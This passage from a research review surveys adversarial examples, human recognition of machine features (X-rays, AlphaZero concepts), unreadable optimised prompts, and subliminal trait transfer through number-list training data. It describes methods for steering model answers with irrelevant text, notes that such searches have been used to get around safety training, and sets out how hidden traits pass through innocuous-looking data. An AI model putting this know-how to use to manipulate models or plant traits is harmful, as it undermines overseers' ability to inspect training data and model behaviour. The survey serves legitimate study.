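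The shifted-target result, in which a network trained on pictures with consistently wrong labels and invisible changes got 43.7% of ordinary pictures right, is harder to explain. Suppose first that PGD raises the original network's frog reading by adding traces of unrelated features, in a combination peculiar to that network. The frog reading then mixes real evidence for frogs with interference, much like the mixtures that Goh constructed, and Engstrom and colleagues' answer to Goh applies here too. A new network trained on the altered pictures should learn to match visible objects to their wrong labels, and so fail on ordinary pictures. This happened with Nakkiran's filtered attack, whose changes fooled only the network they targeted, but not with ordinary PGD.

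Suppose the new network learns to store its features in the same arrangement as the original. An altered dog then produces a high frog reading in the new network as well, and training on the label "frog" teaches its later layers to connect that reading with the label. An ordinary frog also produces a high frog reading, so the network labels it correctly. Gorton and Lewis suggest something close to this when they write that attacks "encode interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits", but none of their three main experiments tests it. This explanation also requires a network trained on the wrong labels to develop much the same overlaps as one trained on the right labels. That is a stronger condition than Stevinson and colleagues tested, since their networks all learned the same rule.

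The existing evidence does not distinguish this version from Ilyas and colleagues' account. Both predict that network designs which learn more from the shifted set will also be easier to fool with transferred attacks, as the five designs were. Crawford and colleagues' test for bugs does not distinguish them either, because it checks whether an alteration affects other networks of the same design, and both a shared arrangement and a predictive pattern would pass. It would help to train a new network on the shifted set while making it store its features in a different arrangement. If the added patterns predict the labels in their own right, the network should still do well on ordinary pictures.

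The two accounts can describe the same thing under Ilyas and colleagues' definitions. The original network's frog reading is a function of the picture that predicts the label, and a small change can reverse it, so it is a useful non-robust feature however the network computes it. The accounts disagree about where the fragility comes from. Ilyas and colleagues say it depends on the data and on which changes the attacker may make. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to whatever decides the answer, and fragile in one that does not.

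### Would the features be ones people recognise?

If superposition fully explained adversarial examples, what looks like noise in an adversarial change could be the sum of hundreds of faint contributions from familiar features such as fur and wheels. Someone who knew the features and the direction that represents each one could work out what the change does, and would need no new concepts to understand the features. This possibility weakens the argument that adversarial examples reveal features beyond human understanding, and therefore also the argument that no explanation of a classifier can be both faithful and meaningful.

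Even if adversarial examples come from overlapping features, knowing this does not make the classifier easier to predict. Nobody has a list of which features overlap in a full-sized network, and natural pictures rarely contain the combinations that an attacker uses, so a classifier can pass every test on ordinary photographs and still fail on a picture that looks the same to a person. Knowing what each feature means would not be enough to foresee such a failure, because it depends on how the features overlap.

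Superposition also doesn't imply that the features are familiar ones. In the toy networks they are just numbers in a list, and the arithmetic of overlapping arrows is the same whether an arrow stands for fur or for something no one has noticed. Elhage and colleagues deliberately avoided defining a feature as something people can understand. They pointed out that if AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, discovered an important chemical structure, people might not understand it at first.

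## Are these features beyond human concepts, or only beyond human eyesight?

Ilyas and colleagues called non-robust features incomprehensible to humans without distinguishing patterns that people overlook from patterns that people could never understand. A person might fail to understand a feature for any of four reasons.

- The feature is too faint to see, and people would recognise it if someone raised its contrast.
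- People can see it but have no name for it, perhaps because nobody has had a reason to look for it.
- People cannot use it at first, but could learn to from examples or an explanation.
- People could not learn it even with good teaching and plenty of practice.

Only an unlearnable feature would be permanently beyond human concepts. We can't tell from non-robustness alone whether a feature is unlearnable. The average of 100 weak numbers in the worked example is non-robust, but anyone who can add and divide understands it.

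### Patterns too faint to see

We can describe any picture as a sum of waves of brightness. Coarse waves change slowly across the picture and carry the broad shapes, while fine waves change every few pixels and carry edges and texture. A high-pass filter keeps only the fine waves. Researchers trained and tested classifiers on ImageNet photographs that had been through such an extreme high-pass filter that they looked plain grey to a person. The classifiers chose the correct label out of 1,000 half the time.

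No attacker had altered these photographs, so ordinary pictures must contain fine detail that predicts the label. Rescaling the filtered pixel values to a wider range makes this detail easy to notice, so people miss it at least partly because its contrast is low. Even when they notice it, they might not be able to tell which object it belongs to.

Adversarial training makes classifiers less sensitive to changes in fine detail but more sensitive to some coarse changes. In one test, it lowered accuracy on foggy pictures from 85.7% to 55.3%. A classifier can therefore resist small pixel changes without relying on the same features as a person, who usually copes well with fog.

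### Can people guess a network's wrong answers?

People can predict some of a network's mistakes, so they have at least some access to the patterns that mislead it. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this with abstract patterns that an algorithm had evolved to mislead AlexNet, an early image classifier. They showed 200 people 48 of these patterns, each with AlexNet's label and a label taken at random from another pattern, and asked which label the machine had chosen. Participants were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did less well when the alternative was AlexNet's second choice, such as "pretzel" instead of "bagel" for a round golden blob, but they still beat chance.

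For most of their experiments, Zhou and Firestone reported the share of participants who did better than chance, which was often around 90%. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this measure makes weak agreement look strong. When participants had 48 labels to choose from, two matches in 48 pictures counted as beating chance, and blindfolded participants would have scored 45% on this measure. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as average agreement with the machine.

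| Pictures | Options | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | AlexNet's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | AlexNet's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Pictures like television static | 8 pictures for each label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Handwritten digits with altered pixels | 9 digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
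| Photographs with a small altered patch | Machine's label or a random one | 73.5% | 50% |

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that participants were using colour or outline to rule out unlikely labels. One pattern that the network called "volcano" contains a fluorescent orange curve, so they offered "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which could contain such a curve. Across ten patterns with labels chosen this way, participants agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. With random labels for the same patterns, they agreed 49.8% of the time. The network had chosen from 1,000 labels and was over 99% confident in its choice. People noticed the orange curve too, but it did not lead them to choose "volcano" over the other labels.

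Most of these pictures contain patterns that anyone can see, so they do not show whether people respond to invisible changes. The altered digits come closer to testing this, but the attack changed up to 14% of the pixels, and agreement on them was only five points above chance.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) used changes as small as those in ordinary attacks. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked. For example, one version of an omelette photograph might be altered to raise networks' score for "cat" and the other to raise their score for "truck". In some blocks of trials participants picked the more cat-like picture, and in others the more truck-like one. Because the same pair appeared with both questions, a general preference for the sharper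 or cleaner picture could not produce the predicted answers to both.

When the researchers changed each colour value by at most 2 out of 255, participants chose the predicted picture 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that had played no part in making the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. Changes of up to 16 affected people more, and the average over all sizes was five to seven points above guessing. With 389 participants, the 52% result is enough to show that the effect exists, but it is much smaller than the effect on the network.

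Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images. Participants found pictures more convincing when the changes came from a vision transformer. Those changes tended to follow edges in the photograph, and participants' preferences correlated weakly (0.16) with the strength of the edges in the changes. Participants may therefore have been responding partly to an ordinary but very faint visual cue, like the traces of robust features that Goh measured in the relabelled pictures. If so, people fail to see that part of an adversarial change only because it is so faint. The experiments don't show what the rest of the change is, which affects networks but hardly affects people.

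### A property of the object or a by-product of the method

People who learn to see a predictive pattern may still learn little about the object. Buckner (2020) explores this in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both descriptions equally well, but we expect only the greenness to continue. The philosopher W. V. Quine suggested that evolution gave people a sense of similarity that favours useful categories like green.

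Buckner points out that this gives us a reason to trust our own categories, but not to reject all others. Non-robust features do not look natural to us, but they still predict the labels of new pictures. Tetrachromatic birds, which have an extra type of colour-detecting cell, see contrasts in plumage that most people cannot. Networks might likewise detect something real that human eyes miss.

Non-robust features might also be artefacts, which predict something useful but come from the way a device or method handles the data. A lens flare in a photograph indicates where the light source is, although the scene contains no flare. Buckner proposes two tests. If very different methods find the same feature, it is less likely to be an artefact of one of them. If changing the feature lets us control something in the world, that is strong evidence that the feature is real.

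The existing evidence is mixed on whether different methods can use the same non-robust patterns. Networks of five designs learned to label ordinary pictures from the same patterns, but Li and colleagues found that the patterns were of little use to networks that learned without labels. Buckner acknowledges that whether something counts as an artefact also depends on the purpose. A pattern that reveals which scanner took a picture is no help in diagnosing a disease, but it is useful for tracing where the picture came from.

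### Useful signals that nobody has named

Medical images are a good place to look for unnamed features, because specialists have already studied them closely. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* lists several surprising findings. Networks can estimate a person's blood pressure, sex and smoking status from a photograph of the retina, and they can use a knee X-ray to estimate how much pain a patient feels.

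Mouton and colleagues looked for non-robust features in medical images by repeating the random-target experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, changing each pixel value by at most 4/255. On unaltered microscope images of tissue (the PathMNIST collection), the newly trained network had a balanced accuracy of 59.24%, where guessing gives 11%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each class, so a network cannot score well just by favouring the most common class. On chest X-rays that may show pneumonia (PneumoniaMNIST), the network scored 81.62%, where guessing gives 50%.

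Some of this accuracy may come from robust feature leakage, which a shifted-target set would have excluded.

The researchers also compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones on clean pictures and on pictures with noise, blur, altered contrast and similar damage.

| Collection | Training | Clean pictures | Damaged pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue (PathMNIST) | Ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% |
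| Tissue (PathMNIST) | Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans (OctMNIST) | Ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| Retinal scans (OctMNIST) | Adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |

Networks did better on clean pictures with ordinary training in all five collections, and better on damaged pictures with adversarial training in all but PneumoniaMNIST. Mouton and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the training method based on where a hospital will use the network. They did not train the ordinary networks on damaged pictures, which might have narrowed the gap.

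Mouton and colleagues describe the non-robust features as uninterpretable, but they did not show enlarged versions of the patterns to pathologists or radiologists. The patterns are probably too faint to see in the 32×32 pictures. It is unknown whether a pathologist would recognise them at higher contrast, or could learn to.

### Race in X-rays

The best-known case of an unnamed signal comes from *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social category, not a biological one. Radiologists generally believe that nobody can tell a patient's race from an X-ray. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient from a group than to a random patient from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5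 and a perfect model gives 1. On X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied the training data, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99.

Gichoya and colleagues then tried to find out what the networks were using. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the diagnoses gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Clipping the brightest pixels, to hide differences in bone density, left the networks' AUC at about 0.95. In most cases, the networks did almost as well with one ninth of the picture as with the whole. After a strong high-pass filter, the radiologists on the team could not tell that the pictures were X-rays, but the networks still performed well. The researchers could not identify any feature that was responsible.

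Later work has identified some of the cues.

- *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) reports that models can predict race from a histogram of the pixel values, which records how many pixels have each brightness and nothing about where they are. The best such model had an AUC of 0.77. The position of the patient during the X-ray also contributes.
- *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) turned a classifier's cues into visible changes and showed them to a panel of experts. More conspicuous bones raised the classifier's score for Black patients, while more upper lung volume and higher collarbones lowered it. The panel suspected that the collarbones reflected whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, but that should have had the opposite effect.
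- *RadDiff* (2026) describes in words how the X-rays that a classifier confidently assigned to White patients differ from those it assigned to Asian patients. It attributes most of the classifier's success to non-biological differences.
- In heart scans, classifiers responded mostly to regions outside the heart, such as fat under the skin and image artefacts, according to *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2024).
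- Race was harder to predict from ultrasound videos of the heart, and the models did not generalise well to other hospitals. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* concludes that these models relied on known differences between the patient groups.

These results and those of Gichoya and colleagues, who found that no suspected cue explained much by itself, could both be right, because many weak cues can add up to a strong one, as the 100 weak numbers did in the worked example. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of features might be partly responsible. If that is the explanation, a radiologist could see and name each cue, and only the network's weighted sum of them would have no name.

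The networks' ability to predict race doesn't show that they rely on non-robust features. They still did better than chance on noisy images (AUC 0.74 to 0.80) and blurred ones (0.64 to 0.72), and Gichoya and colleagues did not attack them with small adversarial changes. So a signal can be hard for people to name without being fragile. The ability to predict race also doesn't show that a network trained to diagnose disease uses that information, as *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* stresses.

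### Chess ideas taught to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted ideas from the program that do not seem to occur in human games, and tried to teach them to people. They treated a concept as a direction in the space of AlphaZero's activations and searched for such directions.

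1. Find positions in which AlphaZero and a weaker version of it prefer different moves. An idea that shows up there is probably one that the program learned late.
2. For each position, take the line of play that AlphaZero prefers and a worse line that it considered and rejected.
3. Find the v with the smallest total size that scores the preferred line at least as high as the worse one at every move.
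4. Look for other positions in which the same v separates good lines from worse ones. Train an early version of AlphaZero on some of them and check whether it improves on the rest.
5. Check whether v is easier to build from the activations that AlphaZero's own games produce than from those that grandmasters' games produce, and discard it if not.

In symbols, step 3 is

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t

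where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred line and the worse line, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of v. Minimising this sum tends to set most entries to zero, which keeps the concept simple.

Step 4 removed 97.6% of the candidates, and step 5 removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 1.75% of the original candidates. Schut and colleagues explain that many of the original candidates represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position.

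The participants were the grandmasters Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster (anonymous) | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
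|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but results this varied imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is still unlikely to be due to chance. It is less clear that the players improved by learning the particular concepts, because no comparison group practised without AlphaZero's lines. The researchers acknowledge that the teaching may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves, although they think players at this level do so anyway.

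In a puzzle illustrating one concept, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero used the bishop to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing, then retreated the bishop to the same square. In one continuation, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, and is better off only because that pawn has moved. Luring a pawn forward is a familiar trick, but the players described some of AlphaZero's plans as "something new" and "not natural". The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

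*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, suggests that AlphaZero often applies different ideas to a position than people do. For example, it gives less weight to the value of the pieces and more to space and activity. On this view, the grandmasters learned new uses for ideas they mostly already had words for. These are probably among the easier machine concepts to teach, since the researchers kept only those that another network could learn and chose some of the world's best players as students.

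### Has anyone found an unlearnable feature?

The drop in scores on two of the chess concepts doesn't show that humans can't learn them. In one case, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the teaching, but afterwards rejected the right move in a similar puzzle because it left Black a pawn ahead. Schut and colleagues think the concept may be hard and need more examples. The lower scores could also be chance, since there were only four puzzles per concept before the teaching and four after.

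There is even less evidence about images. The radiologists who could not recognise the filtered X-rays had not been trained on such pictures, the participants who guessed AlexNet's labels had not been taught how it classifies, and Mouton and colleagues tested only networks. These studies therefore cannot show that any feature is unlearnable. A stronger test would raise the contrast of a non-robust pattern, give people thousands of labelled examples with feedback, and test them on new pictures. Failure would count as evidence only if the teaching was good, so a second group could be taught, by the same method, equally complicated patterns that people are known to be able to learn.

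People might still be unable to learn some features through such training. A weighted sum of 3,072 numbers may depend on so many small contributions that nobody can take them in at a glance, even at high contrast. A person could work out the sum on paper, but that is different from recognising a category. Buckner mentions augmented-reality headsets as a way for people to see such features. If someone sorted pictures correctly while wearing one, the next step would be to check whether they could still do it after taking it off.

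## Do language models make use of text that people cannot read?

The image experiments relied on changes too faint for a person to see, and text has no close equivalent. A pixel's value can move from 0.50 to 0.51, but language models read text as tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed list, often of 32,000 entries or more. An attentive reader can notice when one token is swapped for another. The image results therefore do not show that language models use patterns hidden from people, and researchers have had to look for looser counterparts in text.

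Some researchers search for strings that look like gibberish to people but make a model respond as if it had received an ordinary sentence. Others keep the text readable and vary details that should not matter, such as the placement of typos, until the model changes its answer.

### Strings that translate back into sentences

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, borrowed their title from Ilyas and colleagues (an LLM is a large language model). They started from an ordinary sentence S and searched for a string x from which several models could recover it:

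S′ = argmax over x of Σ log P_M( S | x, t ), summed over all models M and tasks t

Here P_M( S | x, t ) is the probability that model M outputs exactly S when given x and a task t, such as translating x into natural language. A string scores well only if it works for every model in the sum. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ strings of just ten tokens, too many to try, so the search improves one string step by step.

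1. Shuffle the words of S and insert exclamation marks at random places.
2. For each position, use the gradient to list the replacement tokens that look most likely to raise the probability of S.
3. Make a batch of new strings, each with one token replaced by a random choice from these lists.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the other model, then score all the new strings on both models.
5. Keep the best string and return to step 2.

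The researchers used two small open models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. One of their sentences was "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." The search turned it into a jumble that includes "algebra dinner! absolutely 7 do): shortly", stray brackets and fragments of code. It also contains "Carly", "collected", "starfish", "seastar", "arms" and all three numbers.

Duan and colleagues tested whether other models could use such strings by giving them a passage in unnatural form and a question about it in plain English. One test used 100 short passages about invented companies and people, so that a model could not answer from memory. The other used 100 easy problems from GSM8K, a school arithmetic dataset. The table gives the average accuracy of five models that were not used in the search, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the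 largest Llama 3 model at the time.

| Form of the passage | Invented facts | Simple arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with exclamation marks | 54% | 27% |
| Unnatural string | 80% | 54% |

The search starts from the shuffled passages, so the gain of about 27 points in each test comes from what the search changed. The strings also work on models that did not produce them. On arithmetic, Mistral and Vicuna, which produced the strings, averaged 31% with them, less than the five other models did.

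Arithmetic is a better test than asking which company launched a product. A model can often name the company by picking out the only name in the jumbled text, but to count the arms it has to work out which number belongs to which animal.

### Familiar words in the noise

Duan and colleagues explain their results without new concepts. They think that models pick out the familiar words from the noise and use the question to work out how those words fit together. When the researchers deleted tokens one at a time, the model's final activation usually changed more if the token came from the original sentence. They also translated activations from the middle of the network back into words, and found some of the scrambled words in a more natural order.

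Their most informative result is that the strings worked much worse when the search started without the original words and could not use them. If models had a rich vocabulary that people cannot read, the search should have been able to express the sentence in it.

The researchers also argue that the strings contain more than keywords. When they kept only the 70% of tokens that most influenced the model, four models scored between 12% and 25% on the arithmetic problems, against 41% to 75% with the unnatural strings. But this is a weak test of keywords because the shortened text can lose necessary information. In the starfish problem, it lost the number 14, so no reader could have added up the arms. The shuffled passages are a fairer baseline because they keep every word, and models still scored clearly higher with the unnatural strings. The search may have placed words next to the numbers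 they belong with, or added tokens that signal structure. Duan and colleagues did not distinguish between these possibilities.

Other work suggests that models can do without normal sentence structure. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) trained models on artificially distorted versions of English and found that they learned these well if the distortion preserved the meaning. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) deleted words from prompts made of worked examples until the text was no longer natural language, and the shortened prompts performed as well as those from earlier optimisation methods. Deleting words can therefore make text strange to people without adding any information to it.

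### Training on unreadable instructions

Ilyas and colleagues had trained new classifiers on altered pictures, and Duan and colleagues tried something similar with text. They took LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers, had GPT-4 shorten the instructions, and replaced each with an unnatural version, leaving the answers in plain English. They trained three models on these pairs and compared them with models trained on the original instructions, on random tokens, or on answers with no instruction. The table shows accuracy on MixEval, a mixture of existing question sets.

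| Instructions in training | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.7% | 60.5% | 76.0% |
| Unnatural | 54.7% | 60.5% | 74.8% |
| Random tokens | 49.9% | 52.6% | 62.7% |
| None | 51.6% | 58.2% | 63.1% |

Unnatural instructions worked almost as well as the originals. In a separate test, GPT-4o compared pairs of the models' answers and chose those from models trained on unnatural instructions 47% to 52% of the time.

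The controls weaken the result. With no instructions, the two smaller models scored within about three points of what they reached with unnatural instructions. On the multiple-choice questions, Llama-3-8B did best with no instructions (57.9%, against 55.2% with unnatural and 54.5% with original instructions). These models must have learned most of what they did from the plain-English answers. The instructions mattered more for the largest model, which scored almost 12 points lower without them.

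Even that gap does not show that the model learned from something unreadable, because the unnatural instructions in the altered LIMA set still contain many of the original words, which point to the right answer and which a model can use to succeed. The shifted-target pictures were a stricter test, because everything visible in them pointed to the wrong label and a classifier could succeed only by using the invisible patterns.

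Another experiment gives somewhat better evidence that models can learn the unnatural form itself. Duan and colleagues trained models on arithmetic problems in this form and tested them on new problems in the same form. These models averaged 31.8%, against 20.6% for models trained on the original text. But they may have learned a general way to discard noise, which would not require any new concept.

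### Prompts with the same effect

A related line of research began with Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2024), in *Prompts have evil twins*. They looked for a string that makes a model give the same answers as an ordinary prompt, whether or not the model can translate it back. They sampled 100 answers d from the model for an original prompt p* and measured how far a replacement p falls short of it:

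distance ≈ (1/n) Σ [ log P( d | p* ) − log P( d | p ) ]

The distance is zero if every answer is as likely after p as after p*. The first term does not depend on p, so the search only needs to find the string that makes the sampled answers most likely.

For the prompt "Describe the star formation process", a search found an unreadable string that starts with "Produ bundcules" and ends with "of stars efect". Its distance from the original prompt was 4.4. GPT-4 tried to guess the prompt from the answers and proposed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a distance of 16.3. The string was much closer to the original than this sensible question was, but it was not equivalent. If the logarithms are natural, a distance of 4.4 means that a typical answer is about 80 times less likely after the string than after the original prompt.

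Strings found on Vicuna also worked on other companies' models. GPT-4 graded 100 answers from each model and gave the top mark to 75 from Google's Gemini Pro, 62 from GPT-4 itself, and only 36 from Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Other researchers have used similar searches to get around models' safety training.

The search worked best when it started from GPT-4's guess, so familiar words such as "stars" could have been there from the beginning. Melamed and colleagues therefore considered whether the strings were a few important words plus noise that a model ignores. To test this, they replaced single tokens with a symbol for an unknown word. This generally changed the model's behaviour more in the strange prompts than in the ordinary ones, the opposite of what they would expect if most tokens were noise.

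Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined the strings more closely and found them less mysterious. They searched for ten-token prompts that made a model produce exactly the same continuation as an ordinary prompt. In their main experiment, on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, they sorted the tokens by what happened when they deleted or replaced them.

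- The last token was almost impossible to change. It often leads naturally into the first word of the continuation, as in normal text.
- About a fifth of the tokens had no effect and could go. The search has to fill ten places even when it needs fewer.
- Keywords had few substitutes, usually of similar meaning. For example, "Irish" could stand in for "Ireland".
- Fillers had many unrelated substitutes, but the prompt stopped working without something in their place.

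A person could have predicted the effects of some changes. Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one string changed the continuation from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada.

People could also pick out the influential tokens with some success. Tokens that annotators called important had a median of 2 substitutes, against 15 for those they called replaceable. However, the annotators were the paper's four authors, and all four agreed on only 63% of a sample of 50 tokens. They had also already seen the continuation, and someone who saw only the string might not have guessed what it would do.

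Rakotonirina and colleagues then did the same with ordinary prompts. On average, they could delete 61% of the tokens without changing the continuation, and what remained often looked like a list of fragments. So models respond to ordinary text partly as they respond to the strange strings.

Keywords don't fully explain how these prompts work. When the researchers shuffled the tokens of a strange prompt, the continuation shared almost nothing with the original one, even if the last token stayed in place. Shuffling shortened ordinary prompts did about the same damage. The order of the tokens therefore affects the model's output even where people can see no grammar in it. In their replacement test, Melamed and colleagues used a symbol for an unknown word, which may disturb a model more than a real word does. Rakotonirina and colleagues instead tried 10,000 real tokens at each position.

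*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025), a later study by Melamed's group, tested 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters. It similarly found that one token usually mattered far more than the rest, and that the influential tokens were mostly nouns and punctuation. Probes could easily tell strange prompts from ordinary ones by their activations. But setting the most distinctive entries in the activations to zero disrupted both kinds of prompt about equally in most layers, so this test provides no evidence that strange prompts work through a separate set of features.

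### Shorthand that current models can use

All of these studies used automated searches and models that are now old. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, instead asked models to compress documents for another model and to disregard human readers. The results mix languages, symbols, abbreviations and emoji. They are very unlike ordinary text as measured by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. For Llama-3-8B, perplexity rose from about 10 for the original documents to 177 for the compressed versions.

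Students who answered questions from the compressed texts did worse than students who had the originals, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro remained accurate. That comparison covered only ten documents, and Gemini had written the compressed versions itself. Tests across companies are more informative. On one set of 214 questions, Anthropic's Claude scored 94.9% with the original documents, 94.4% with versions compressed by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and 76.6% with versions compressed by Kimi, a Chinese model. Models from different companies can therefore use much of the same shorthand, but some compressed versions are harder for them to use or have lost information.

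The shorthand comes from human sources. A compressed court judgment, for example, uses Chinese legal terms, arrows, and the Greek letters π and Δ, which American lawyers write for plaintiff and defendant. The students had not practised with such texts, and a bilingual lawyer with enough time could probably decode most of the judgment. The study shows that models can use text that people find hard to read, but it does not show that the text expresses something people could not grasp.

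Models may also drift from human usage without anyone asking them to. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) reports that many leading models use grammatical English constructions that people seldom use and find hard to follow. The paper suggests that training for tasks such as coding does not reward ease of reading.

### Readable text with irrelevant details

The closest counterpart of an invisible change to a picture leaves the text entirely readable. Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*, put an irrelevant passage in front of a question with two possible answers. The passage might be a list of ten animals, or a story about a walk in which they could change the wording or the typos of each sentence. They recorded the model's answers to thousands of random versions and estimated how much each choice pushed the answer one way or the other:

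log( P(yes) / P(no) ) ≈ b₀ + b₁(s₁) + b₂(s₂) + … 

where s₁ is the choice in the first slot, b₁(s₁) is its estimated effect, and so on. They then picked the choices that all pushed in the same direction.

Suppose that a model is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no", and that each of 20 sentences can shift the log-odds of "yes" by 0.25. One sentence can raise the chance of "yes" only from 50% to 56%. If the 20 effects have random signs, they mostly cancel. If they all favor "yes", they add up to 5, and the chance rises to 99.3%. The attacker in the worked example on pictures gained so much from 100 weak numbers in the same way.

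The formula usually explained about three quarters of the variation between random passages in open models. For commercial models, the researchers picked cases in which the model did not already give the same answer nearly every time. The table shows how often each model gave one of the two answers after the passages that pushed it most strongly toward and away from that answer.

| Model | What varied | Answer counted | Lowest | Highest |
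|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Animals in a list | "Yes" to being conscious | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Animals in a list | Preferring 5 to 7 | 1% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Typos in a story | "Yes" to causing one harm to prevent five | 31% | 87% |

The individual effects are not always weak. In one example, rewording six sentences raised the probability that a small open model answered "yes" from 6% to 99.93%. That is an average increase of about 1.7 in log-odds per sentence, enough on its own to raise a 50% probability to about 84%.

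Passages that worked on one open model often pushed others in the same direction. Animal lists and some rewordings transferred clearly, but typos did not. This suggests that part of the shared effect comes from ordinary associations. One list that made a model accept causing harm contained a wasp, a rat, a viper, a vulture and a hornet, while the list with the opposite effect had a penguin, a guinea pig and a red panda. A person might guess the connection from the lists, but it is harder to see why a particular set of misspellings should affect a moral judgement.

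Boix-Adsera and Tessler show that details people would dismiss can steer a model, but their experiments do not show that those details help it answer any question correctly. They compare the effect to training data that passes on a trait without mentioning it. They also suggest that their passages, like adversarial pictures, "are not bugs, they are features", because each detail may be weakly correlated with an answer in some real sense. But Ilyas and colleagues defined a useful feature by its correlation with the correct label, and there is no correct answer to whether 5 is preferable to 7.

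None of these studies ran a text equivalent of the shifted-target experiment, which settled this point for pictures. To run one, researchers would need strings whose familiar words point to one answer and whose unreadable parts push models towards another. They would train a new model on these strings, labelled with the second answer, then test it on ordinary text. If the model did well, that would show that the unreadable parts carry information also present in normal language. Such strings may be hard to make, since those that Duan and colleagues built without the original words worked much worse.

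## Can training data pass on a trait that it never mentions?

An unreadable prompt affects a language model only while the model is processing it, but training data can change a model permanently, and people may see nothing strange in the data. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues trained language models on lists of numbers that other models had written. The trained models picked up preferences, such as a liking for owls, that appeared nowhere in the lists. Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment, disputed its cause and looked for ways to detect it.

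### From a prompt about cats to a student that names cats

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the original procedure.

1. Make two copies of one model. Give one copy, the teacher, a system prompt (an instruction that precedes every conversation) telling it that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. Ask the teacher to continue thousands of short lists of three-digit numbers, such as 378, 232, 489, 550.
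3. Throw away every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune the other copy, the student, on the remaining lists. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further. The student never receives the prompt about cats.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal in many different ways, and count the answers that name a cat.

Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 10,000 lists. The model named a cat in 9.5% of its answers before training and 39.0% afterwards. Cloud and colleagues had found stronger and more consistent effects in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and had also passed traits on through computer code and written-out reasoning.

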